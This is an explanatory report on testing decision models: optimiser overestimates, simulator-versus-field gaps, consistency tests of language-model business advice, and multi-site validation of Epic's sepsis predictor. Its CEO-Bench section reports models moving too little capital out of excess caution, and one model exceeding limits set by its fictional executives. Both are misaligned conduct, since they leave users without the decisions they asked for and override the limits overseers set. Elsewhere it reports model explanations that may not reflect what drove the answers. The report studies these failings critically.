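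*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes overestimating a plan's savings from regret, the loss from failing to pick the best option. When the manager chooses among ten equal plans, regret is zero, but the manager still loses money if the overestimate leads to spending $120,000 to save $100,000.

Running a simulation more times reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a wrong rule. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose until 99% of the maximum dose, then falls to zero at the maximum. A straight line fits almost all the data very well, so an optimiser using that line will recommend the maximum dose and predict 99.5% of the best achievable benefit, when the true benefit is zero. Checking the line by fitting a second one to fresh data won't reveal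 the error, because the second line will be the same.

Researchers tested whether model-based estimates can show gains where none exist, using the problem of assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work. They built an artificial population in which no assignment could beat a random one, and applied a published method to it. The method estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugees range from 22% to 75%. The real gains may still be above zero, and one of the original teams has since produced estimates that avoid the problem. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported a gain from an optimised decision, 53 used a model to estimate the gain, and 35 of those used the same model that had chosen the decision.

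### Shrinkage, robust optimisation and stress tests

Shrinkage pulls each estimate towards the average of all the options. If the true savings vary between plans with standard deviation τ and the estimates have errors with standard deviation σ, the best correction keeps a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of each plan's distance from the average. When τ and σ are equal, a plan estimated at $131,000 against an average of $100,000 shrinks to $115,500. If every estimate is equally noisy, the predicted savings change but the ranking stays the same. If some are noisier than others, a plan with a more precise estimate may overtake one whose original estimate was higher. The organisation has to know roughly how large its errors are to apply the correction. Shrinkage also understates the savings from a truly outstanding plan and doesn't correct an error that all the estimates share.

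Robust optimisation picks the action with the least bad worst result across a set of plausible assumptions. If the shop thinks a promotion could raise mean demand to anywhere between 100 and 160 units, the robust order is about 148 units.

| Order | Average cost if mean demand is 100 | Average cost if mean demand is 160 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 113 | 51 | 283 |
| 148 | 96 | 99 |

The larger order is a form of insurance that costs 45 in every ordinary week. It does better on average than always ordering 113 only if demand surges to 160 in more than about one week in five. A narrower range would cost less but give less protection, and the method doesn't determine which range to use. It also covers only the uncertainties the modeller includes. The three papers in Bastani and colleagues' sample that used robust optimisation varied their models' parameters but assumed the form of the model was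 right.

A stress test runs a finished plan under specified bad conditions. If a winter outbreak brings the ward seven patients a day and each stays four days, the ward can discharge only 5.5 a day from its present 22 beds, so once it is full the queue grows by about 1.5 people a day. With 24 beds the queue still grows by one a day, so the ward could not cope with a long outbreak at either size. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Assured Autonomy*, recommend such tests because average performance is a weak guide to rare failures. They also recommend similar checks and hard limits for language models that act in operations. A stress test covers only the conditions somebody has thought of and does not estimate how likely they are, so the hospital must still decide how much preparation is worth paying for.

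### Simulated gains and real ones

Some of the best comparisons between simulation and reality come from online retail. Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2023), in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, trained ordering policies in a simulator that replayed past demand, then ran trials at a large online retailer. In the simulator, their best policy earned 17.8% more than a standard stock rule, counting sales revenue minus purchase costs. In two randomised trials of several months each, covering thousands of products, it earned 3.5% and 2.7% more than the retailer's existing system. The gap doesn't measure the simulator's error exactly, because the periods differed and the existing system may have been better than the simulated rule, but a manager who had budgeted for 17.8% would have greatly overestimated the gain. An earlier policy, trained on a simpler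 model of deliveries, gained 9.6% in the simulator and showed no significant gain in its trial.

The simulator did better at predicting stock levels. The earlier policy cut actual inventory by 15.2%, which was within the range the simulator predicted.

Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, compared an Amazon simulator with two later deployments, a year-long randomised one covering about 20,000 products and a three-month one covering about 100,000. Even with actual demand as input, the simulator's weekly totals of arriving stock were off by 13.2% and 11.8% on average. It was much less accurate for single products, where simulated orders explained only 24% of the variation in real ones. Yet a forecasting model trained on the simulator's output for the new ordering policy had lower error than the same model trained on real records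 from older policies, by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points in the first deployment and 12.5 to 18.7 in the second.

Alibaba's results show how much the design of a comparison matters. In July 2024 the company tried an ordering policy, also trained in simulation, on 10% of its imported products. These products spent 9.5 fewer days in stock than the other 90%. But Alibaba had picked them because they had problems, and some would probably have improved anyway. When it extended the policy to all imported products and most domestic ones in April 2025, time in stock fell by one day for imported products and two days for domestic ones. Even these figures come from comparing real results with a simulation of the old system, because too few products were still using that system for a direct comparison.

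*Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) argues for field experiments over simulation, because simulations cannot reproduce demand that went unrecorded while a product was out of stock. One design switches all products at random between the old and new inventory policies over time.

Hospitals rarely compare a simulation's predictions with what happens after they follow its advice. *Patient flow within UK emergency departments* reviewed 21 simulation studies, of which three reported that the hospital had made the changes the simulation supported. In one of them, a hospital began treating some patients as soon as staff had assessed them, and the fall in breaches of the four-hour waiting target closely matched the prediction. *A systematic review of simulation methods applied to cancer care services* found 51 papers, none of which mentioned putting the findings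 into practice. Azamfirei and colleagues found that hospital-wide digital twins were mostly prototypes and simulations, and that no study of a twin for a ward or care process had compared how patients fared with and without it.

The published record probably understates how often hospitals act on advice from simulation studies. *A review on the relation between simulation and improvement in hospitals* (van Lent, VanBerkel and van Harten, 2012) found that 16 of 89 papers reported at least partial use of their recommendations, and only three gave any data on the results. The reviewers also wrote to the papers' authors, and 18 of the 41 who replied said the hospital had carried out at least some of the advice. Fourteen said their model had proved at least partly correct, although only seven reported any evaluation of the changes.

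## Advice from large language models

A language model can give advice without most of the inputs an optimiser needs, which are a goal, a list of possible actions and some limits. For example, a manager can paste in a supplier's e-mail and a stock report, ask what to do about a late order, and get back a recommended action with reasons. That recommendation depends on assumptions about whatever the manager didn't mention, such as how important it is to avoid a stockout compared with keeping cash free, and the answer may not state these assumptions.

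A language model's proposal reaches a busy manager with a plausible justification attached, so the manager may do little more than sign it. Park calls this "delegated judgement". The justification is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) cites research showing that a model's explanation may not reflect what drove its answer. Some justifications cite sources that don't exist, as happened in one consultancy's report.

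Advice from large language models is hard to test because often no correct answer is on record. A company can check its invoice checker's results against confirmed frauds, but if it asks a language model whether to drop a supplier, it will never learn what would have happened under the other choice. Standard tests are also scarce, and US guidance on banks' models excludes generative AI. Researchers therefore often measure how consistent the advice is.

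### Repeat stability, rewording and stated confidence

Repeat stability is a model's tendency to give the same recommendation when asked the same question again in a new session. Recommendations can vary because models normally choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the answers are nearly repeatable.

Invariance to rewording is a model's tendency to give the same recommendation when the wording changes but the decision doesn't, for example when the two options are listed in the opposite order. Stated confidence is the figure a model gives when the user asks how sure it is. A stated confidence of 80% is calibrated if such answers are right 80% of the time, and checking this requires recorded outcomes.

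A model's high stated confidence does not guarantee that its recommendation is stable. Vardi and Sedoc asked GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.3 70B whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 tickets for a 1,000-seat one. Both models stated 100% confidence but changed their recommendation when the researchers repeated the question, and also when they reworded it.

### The same odds in different words

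A 60% chance of success is also a 40% chance of failure, so either description should lead to the same advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with a benchmark called FRAMEBENCH-HPS. It contains 240 invented scenarios, split equally between four areas: healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. Each concerns one consequential action, such as making an investment. The researchers set the chance of a good outcome at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% and described it in neutral, gain or loss wording, which produced 2,880 prompts. Seven models, run at temperature zero, answered yes, no or uncertain.

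In 6,644 cases, a model gave usable answers to all three wordings of a scenario at the same probability. The model's recommendation differed between the gain and loss wordings in 2,153 of those cases (32.4%).

| Model | Recommendation changed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% |
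| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% |

Answers switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42 groups (0.63%). The most common change, in 1,301 groups, was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. This change can still matter in an office that refers a loan application to a specialist after an "uncertain" answer but rejects it after a "no".

Ordinary randomness explains little of the disagreement between answers to gain and loss wording. In a follow-up with three of the models and 32 of the scenarios, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the questions in a conversational style and asked each one three times. Answers to identical wording disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons, while answers to gain and loss wording disagreed in 34.3%. Stating both probabilities in the question reduced the rate of changes between gain and loss wording from 34.2% to 6.7%. Telling the models to work out the second probability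 themselves reduced it only to 22.8%. A deployer could easily build its software to state both probabilities.

The study measured only consistency, so a model that answered "no" to everything would have received a perfect score. Six of the seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### The reliance certificate

In September 2026, Vardi and Sedoc proposed a way to test a single recommendation when nobody knows the right answer. Their reliance certificate covers choices between two options. The model first gives a reference recommendation at temperature zero. A second language model then writes variations of the question, the first model answers them, and software counts how often the recommendation reverses. The tests have four tiers, and one reversal fails a tier.

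| Tier | What changes | Example | Category after a reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T0 | Nothing (ten repeats) | Is a laptop or a tablet better for college students? | No Warrant |
| T1 | The wording | Is a tablet or a laptop worse for college students? | No Warrant |
| T2 | The question gets narrower | Which is better for engineering students? | Conditional Warrant |
| T3 | The question gets broader or moves to a related case | Which is better for high-school students? | Basic Warrant |

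A recommendation that passes all four tiers is rated Strong Warrant. A reversal at an early tier determines the category, regardless of later results. In the T1 example, a model that first recommended the laptop passes if it now answers "tablet". The procedure takes about 30 questions per recommendation, including eight each at T2 and T3.

The category helps a manager decide what to check. Conditional Warrant means the advice depends on a detail the question left out, such as what the students are studying. Basic Warrant is a reason not to reuse the advice elsewhere. No Warrant may only mean that the two options are about equally good, in which case it is reasonable for the model's answers to vary.

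Vardi and Sedoc first tested the certificate with seven models on 100 questions about everyday and professional topics. GPT-5.6 Sol received No Warrant on 25 questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 81. About 21 people also answered each question. They tended to agree with one another more on questions where the models received a stronger warrant, a statistically significant link for six of the models. For five models, the certificate also helped predict human agreement after the researchers accounted for stated confidence.

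A further test used 40 questions in ten sets of four, with one question per category in each set. Experts had written or reviewed the questions and decided the expected categories in advance. The average assigned category never fell as the expected category rose, and the upward trend was significant for five of six models. The share of questions where the assigned and expected categories matched exactly ranged from 30% for GPT-4.1 nano to 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Where the experts preferred one option, every recommendation in a category above No Warrant matched their preference.

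That last result is encouraging, but it covers only 30 questions, all written to fit the certificate's categories. Passing still doesn't show that advice is right. Eight narrower questions may not cover the one circumstance that applies to the company. A model can also give the same wrong answer to every variation, and Vardi and Sedoc warn that a "stubborn" model could earn Strong Warrant for everything. Agreement among people doesn't show that advice is right either, because many people can share a mistake.

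The certificate also depends on the model. For example, the question of whether labour costs or schedule delays matter more when estimating a project's cost received all four categories across the seven models.

### What the vendor's training rules out

Advice can be stable because the vendor's training allows little variation. Park calls the range of recommendations a model can still produce after this training its "behavioural feasible set". In Park's account, an organisation can vary the advice within that range by changing its prompts, but only the vendor can widen the range.

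Park tested this with 20 business dilemmas. Each had one option that fitted the values vendors train for, such as safety or honesty, and one that favoured profit or efficiency. In one dilemma, tests at a food company show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either halt production or carry on and monitor it. Each model answered 50 times under neutral wording, then 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure, from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. Park counted a reversal when the option that fitted the vendor's values got at least half the answers under neutral wording but less than half under pressure.

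| Model | Dilemmas where the vendor-aligned option led at first | Reversals under pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

Park also derives how far a model must move to reverse its preference. If the model chooses the vendor-aligned option with probability p under neutral wording, its distance from an even split, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard gauge of the difference between two distributions), is −½ ln(4p(1 − p)). The distance is 0.51 when p is 0.9 and 1.61 when p is 0.99. A reversal is possible only if training allows at least that much movement. Nobody outside the vendor can observe how much movement training allows, so in practice the formula mainly shows that a strong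 initial preference is hard to shift.

Training also changed the model's priorities. Across eight decisions that required ranking five groups of stakeholders, the untrained Llama put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. After training, those figures were 28% and 42%.

The Llama comparison probably exaggerates how much flexibility training removed. In the ten dilemmas where the untrained model leaned towards the vendor-aligned option, it chose that option only 58% of the time on average, so a small push was enough to reverse the preference. A buyer can also want rigidity. A food company, for example, should be glad of an adviser that recommends halting production however hard the shareholders press. Rigidity is a problem when an organisation has a good reason to choose the other option, and the gap between GPT and Claude suggests that it is worth testing for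 this before choosing a vendor.

### Caution in the wrong places

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 on six descriptions of business data in which a correlation did not establish a cause. In one, firms that had adopted AI had labour costs 15% lower on average, which could reflect their size or industry. When the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, between 91.7% and 100% of each model's answers named a specific problem of this kind. When it asked for management advice to present at a meeting, only 6.7% to 18.3% did.

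The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the academic prompt included an explicit instruction to consider causal relationships. But few managers would add that instruction, and automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice, makes confident advice given without it dangerous. A one-sentence follow-up request to reconsider the causal relationships raised the share of cautious answers to between 73% and 100%.

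Models can also be too cautious. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, June 2026) introduced CEO-Bench, a benchmark in which a model moves capital between the divisions of an invented company. The model receives the accounts, past decisions, some hard limits and conflicting advice from four fictional executives. Fixed rules then score how well its plan weighs the advice, suits the company's condition, takes account of past decisions and respects the limits.

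The researchers ran five models once on each of 13 scenarios. Gemma 4 27B had the highest average score (73.9), followed by GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen-Plus, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Nemotron Nano 9B (63.9). Of the 65 plans, 60 respected the hard limits. The most common fault, in 21 plans, was moving too little capital. In one scenario, a division's market had shrunk by 35%, but Claude 3.5 Haiku moved only 3% of the capital on the grounds that the division still had long-term potential. In another, it moved 21%, following the marketing chief and exceeding limits that the finance and technology chiefs had set out.

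The models are small or older, and no human executives attempted the scenarios. The scoring also depends on how bold the designers think a company should be. They cite a McKinsey analysis in which firms that moved more capital created more value, but Okumura's follow-up question would also apply to that correlation.

### Asking a second model

A manager who doubts one model can ask two more and follow the majority. If each of the three models is right with probability p and they err independently, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. At p = 0.601, this is 64.9%. If they always err together, the majority is right 60.1% of the time, the same as a single model.

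*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined test results for as many as 349 models and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. More accurate models made more similar errors. On one set of questions, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither firm had disclosed any link between them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of the same problem across providers in a small exploratory test, in which all four models missed the same 6 of 46 difficult science questions.

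The figure of 60.1% comes from *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026), which collected daily buy or sell calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same stock, all three calls were to buy about 96% to 97% of the time. The correlation ρ between their errors was 0.96. By the formula 3/(1 + 2ρ), the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent advisers. Their majority call was right 59.9% of the time.

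Some of the correlation between the models' errors is automatic, since models that nearly always recommend "buy" will be wrong on the same days. Zhang also left out recommendations to hold a stock, which may hide some disagreement, and most of the stocks were in technology companies. Even so, a unanimous "buy" gave an investor little more information than a "buy" from a single model.

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, tested leading models on seven common business dilemmas. The models mostly favoured differentiation over commoditisation, supporting workers with AI over automating their jobs, and the long term over the short term. They gave this advice largely regardless of the company's situation, though each recommendation may be good for many firms. Because the models shared these preferences, a company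 that consulted a second vendor's model would probably have received the same advice.

### Business results

The best field evidence on whether such advice helps a business comes from a randomised trial of an older model with small businesses in Kenya, reported in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026). According to the version in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers recruited 640 owners and gave half of them access to a GPT-4 adviser over WhatsApp from May to November 2023.

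Otis and colleagues could not distinguish the average effect of advice from a large language model on revenue and profit from zero. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15%, while struggling owners lost nearly 10%. The researchers attribute the losses to owners who followed generic or misleading advice because they lacked the judgement to filter it out. Subgroup effects are less certain than an overall result, but this one gives organisations a reason to check whether the advice helps some users and harms others.

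Current models are far more capable, but no published trial seems to have measured how their advice affects a firm's results. Buteau summarises a trial of 515 startups in which founders who had guidance on where to use AI earned nearly double the revenue of those who didn't. The trial tested help with adopting AI, so it doesn't show that a model's recommendations were good.

### Letting a solver check the proposal

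In *Assured Autonomy*, Tinglong Dai and colleagues propose limiting the damage from bad recommendations by dividing the work. A language model suggests an action or writes down the problem, and methods from operations research, the mathematical study of decisions, check its output before any action is taken. Dai and colleagues argue that instructions in a prompt are not enforceable limits, so a separate program should enforce the limits.

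Suppose a retailer asks for next week's orders of three products. The model reads the contracts and records minimum orders of 60, 50 and 40 pallets, and a warehouse limit of 120. A solver, the program that searches for a plan within the limits, finds that none exists, because the minimums add up to 150. It returns the four conflicting limits, and the model prompts the manager to say which one can change. Once there is a workable plan, a second program searches a range of plausible conditions for those that would make it most expensive. If that cost is too high, the software falls back on a simple ordering rule or passes the decision to a person. Dai and colleagues would also log every correction and treat frequent corrections as a warning.

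The solver can check only the problem it receives. If the language model overlooks a clause saying that one product needs refrigeration, the solver will accept a plan that stores it unrefrigerated. Worse, a language model that tries to resolve a conflict between constraints on its own could delete a real limit. Somebody who knows the warehouse still has to read the language model's formulation of the problem.

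Parts of this arrangement already work in the laboratory. Dai and colleagues cite a late-2025 study in which teams of AI agents played the Beer Game, an exercise where each firm in a supply chain orders from the next and delays cause large swings in orders. The agents had lower total costs than human teams, but their performance depended heavily on what information they shared and what limits applied to extreme orders. Researchers have also built benchmarks in which a model uses a solver's error reports to repair a faulty formulation. The full arrangement, with worst-case tests, monitoring and a fallback, is still a proposal, and Dai and colleagues call their article conceptual.

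## Testing a model before use and at each new site

A model that predicts well at one hospital may do little better than chance at another, so an organisation needs evidence of how well the model performs on its own cases before relying on the advice. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking the target | Whether the recorded outcome matches the one the organisation cares about | How well the model predicts either |
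| Held-out testing | How well the model predicts similar cases it has not seen | How it performs in other periods or places |
| Testing on later data | Whether it still works months or years on | How it performs elsewhere |
| External validation at another site | How it performs where none of its training data came from | How it will perform at the next site |
| Silent running | Its accuracy and number of alerts on the organisation's live data | Whether staff will act on the alerts |
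| Outcome trial | Whether people fare better with the advice than without it | Whether they would elsewhere, with other staff |

Much of the best evidence on these tests comes from one product, the Epic Sepsis Model, which the health record software company Epic Systems released in 2018. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment saves lives. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using it when independent researchers published a thorough test in 2021.

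### Checking the target

The recorded outcome may be a poor proxy for the one the organisation cares about. ImpactPro, a health-care model studied by Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), used cost as a proxy for need and systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients, as Coston (2026) explains in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. Even a perfect forecast of costs would have this fault, and testing on held-out records would not reveal it, because those records contain the same proxy.

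Construct validity is the degree to which a model predicts what its owner means it to predict. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) suggests checking it by writing down what the organisation would ask an oracle, then comparing that question with the available data. A child welfare hotline would ask whether a child will come to harm in the next year. Its records show whether somebody reported the family again, but people can report a family when there is no harm, or fail to report harm that occurs.

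Coston turns part of this check into a statistical test of discriminant validity, which requires a model to predict the intended outcome better than one it should not predict, such as race. The test recalibrates the model's scores separately for each outcome, calculates each person's error on each outcome, and checks whether the errors are reliably larger for the outcome the model should not predict. A hospital could use the same method to check whether a score predicts poor health better than it predicts high bills.

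Coston tried the test on a model that uses admission test scores and college grades to predict which law students will get above-median first-year grades. The model passed for gender because it predicted grades and bar exam results better than it predicted gender. It failed for race, as did a version trained to hide race. Coston treats a failure as inconclusive because too small a sample can also cause one. This failure is especially hard to interpret because 93% of the people in the data are white, so even a score with no information about race could fail. Guessing a 93% chance that each person is white gives an average squared error of only 0.065, whereas guessing a 50% chance of above-median grades gives 0.25.

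Experts disagree about how to define sepsis, and a model's measured accuracy depends on the definition used. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model against three standard definitions at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Boston. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition used in US hospital quality reports, 0.89 under the one most common in research and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance. The number of sepsis cases among the same 198,494 hospital visits ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

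### Held-out cases and later data

Held-out testing sets aside some past cases during training and uses them to measure the finished model. Without it, a model that had memorised its training records would look perfect. The cases should normally be split by person. In the 2021 test of Epic's model, 27,697 patients accounted for 38,455 hospital stays, so a random split by stay would have put many patients in both the training and test sets.

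Held-out cases come from the same place and period as the training data, so they reflect the same practices, such as which blood tests doctors order on arrival. Testing on later data removes part of this overlap. Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues (2020) used both kinds of test on a Duke University model in *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*. Mass General Brigham trained its copy of the second version of Epic's sepsis model on visits from January to May 2023 and tested it on visits from March to August 2024. A model that performs well on later data can still get worse afterwards, so monitoring has to continue once it is in use.

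### The first Epic model at new hospitals

Epic reported an AUROC of between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model, based on three sites. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays (18%), and only 843 of those patients had sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 patients with sepsis, 67% of all cases. Doctors had given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients it caught, so its alerts could have given doctors new information about only 7% of all patients with sepsis.

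*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled this result with two other studies and found an average AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). But AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across the nine hospitals in one of the studies. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. It was barely better than chance at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis.

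Researchers suspect that the gap between Epic's figures and theirs came largely from how Epic defined what its model should predict. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply differently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the score rises at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria at 2:00. A careless test would credit the model with almost two hours' warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

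Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested this by counting only the scores from before treatment began. Dutta and colleagues report that the first version's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. This suggests that much of the model's apparent performance came from detecting what doctors already suspected, but it doesn't show how much the antibiotic inputs, billing codes and ordinary differences between hospitals each contributed.

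Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic disputed the Michigan study, objecting that its low alert threshold would produce more false alarms. The objection is fair as regards the number of alerts, but the threshold does not affect the AUROC. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently. A hospital buying the model would still have cared more about the Michigan definition, because a warning is of little use once treatment has started.

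### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction tool in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 past visits to do this. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 visits at four health systems that had tuned the model and put it into use. For each health system, they found the threshold at which the model catches 60% of sepsis cases. In the table below, specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom the model correctly leaves unflagged.

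| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

The second version of the model performed better than the first at every site. Over the same visits, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. But a hospital can't rely on another hospital's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught well under 60% of the cases there.

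The 60% also leaves out some patients. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model gave advance warning of only about 42% of them all.

Some of the variation in AUROC reflects differences in the mix of patients. About two-thirds of visits at Mass General Brigham ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and it's easy to rank a patient with a sprained wrist below one with pneumonia. The AUROC there was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. Similarly, the two systems with the highest AUROCs in the table had the shortest typical visits, about five hours.

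With any of the four systems, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the total but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. With so many false alerts, staff may stop looking at them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), a commentary, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

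The result also depends on what the researchers count. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested an untuned copy of the second version on 31,951 visits at Tufts Medicine. When they used only the highest score from each visit, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were about 6 false alerts for each true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. The first method makes the model look better because it ignores early false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis, and because most patients without sepsis leave within hours, which gives the model little time to be wrong about them. The tuned copies at the four health systems performed better, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions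 over 12 hours.

Epic responded to the review by Patel and colleagues in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. It said that the review mostly covered first-generation models, and that the current sepsis model can adapt to each site and has passed independent validation at four health systems. Both points are correct, but in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, slightly more than the 95 using the second.

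Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke, has had steadier results. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system, and found AUROCs from 0.906 to 0.960. This is strong evidence that a model can work well at new sites. The results can't be compared fairly with those for Epic's model, though, because emergency departments are the easiest setting and all four belonged to one organisation. At Mass General Brigham, the second version of Epic's model predicted sepsis in the next eight hours with an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

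### The effect of the base rate

The positive predictive value falls when sepsis is rarer, just as it fell for the invoice checker when fraud was rarer. Suppose a model has 60% sensitivity and 88% specificity at two hospitals that each see 10,000 patients.

| | 6.4% have sepsis | 1.8% have sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with sepsis | 640 | 180 |
| Correct alerts (60% of them) | 384 | 108 |
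| Patients without sepsis | 9,360 | 9,820 |
| False alerts (12% of them) | 1,123 | 1,178 |
| Positive predictive value | 25% | 8% |

In general, if a share π of patients has sepsis, the positive predictive value is

sensitivity × π / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

An alert from this model multiplies the odds of sepsis by 0.60/0.12, or 5, at either hospital. The odds rise from about 1:15 to 1:3 at the first hospital and from about 1:55 to 1:11 at the second. A nurse at the second hospital would therefore see 11 false alerts for every correct one, compared with 3 at the first.

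The two rates come from the Oregon system and MetroHealth. MetroHealth's positive predictive value was 20%, not 8%, because the model's specificity there was 96%. A buyer can't count on a specificity that high, so it should enter its own sepsis rate and a range of plausible specificities into the formula, then check the result on its own patients.

### Silent running

In silent running, the model scores live cases while staff work as usual without seeing the scores. This tests the hospital's real data feeds and shows how many alerts a given threshold would produce. Patel and colleagues recommend silent running as the minimum before clinical use.

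Testing a model silently, with its alerts hidden from staff, keeps the alerts from influencing the results. In a study of four health systems by Wong and colleagues, staff could see the alerts. An alert might have prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that the researchers used, so some alerts could have been counted as correct partly because of the orders they prompted. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

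Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, it flagged 21% of visits and caught 82% of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of 3.4 hours. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged visits that involved sepsis, was 11% at that threshold and did not exceed 50% at any other. A score of 60 did not mean a 60% chance of sepsis.

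The new version seems to depend less on what doctors already suspect. Its AUROC under the research definition did not fall when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before any order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors also order when they suspect sepsis.

### Whether patients did better

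There is little evidence that Epic's sepsis alerts have helped patients. Dutta and colleagues found only one study of the model that suggested better outcomes. In that study, Cull and colleagues (2023) compared patients before and after an alert based on the first version was introduced, and reported that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower afterwards.

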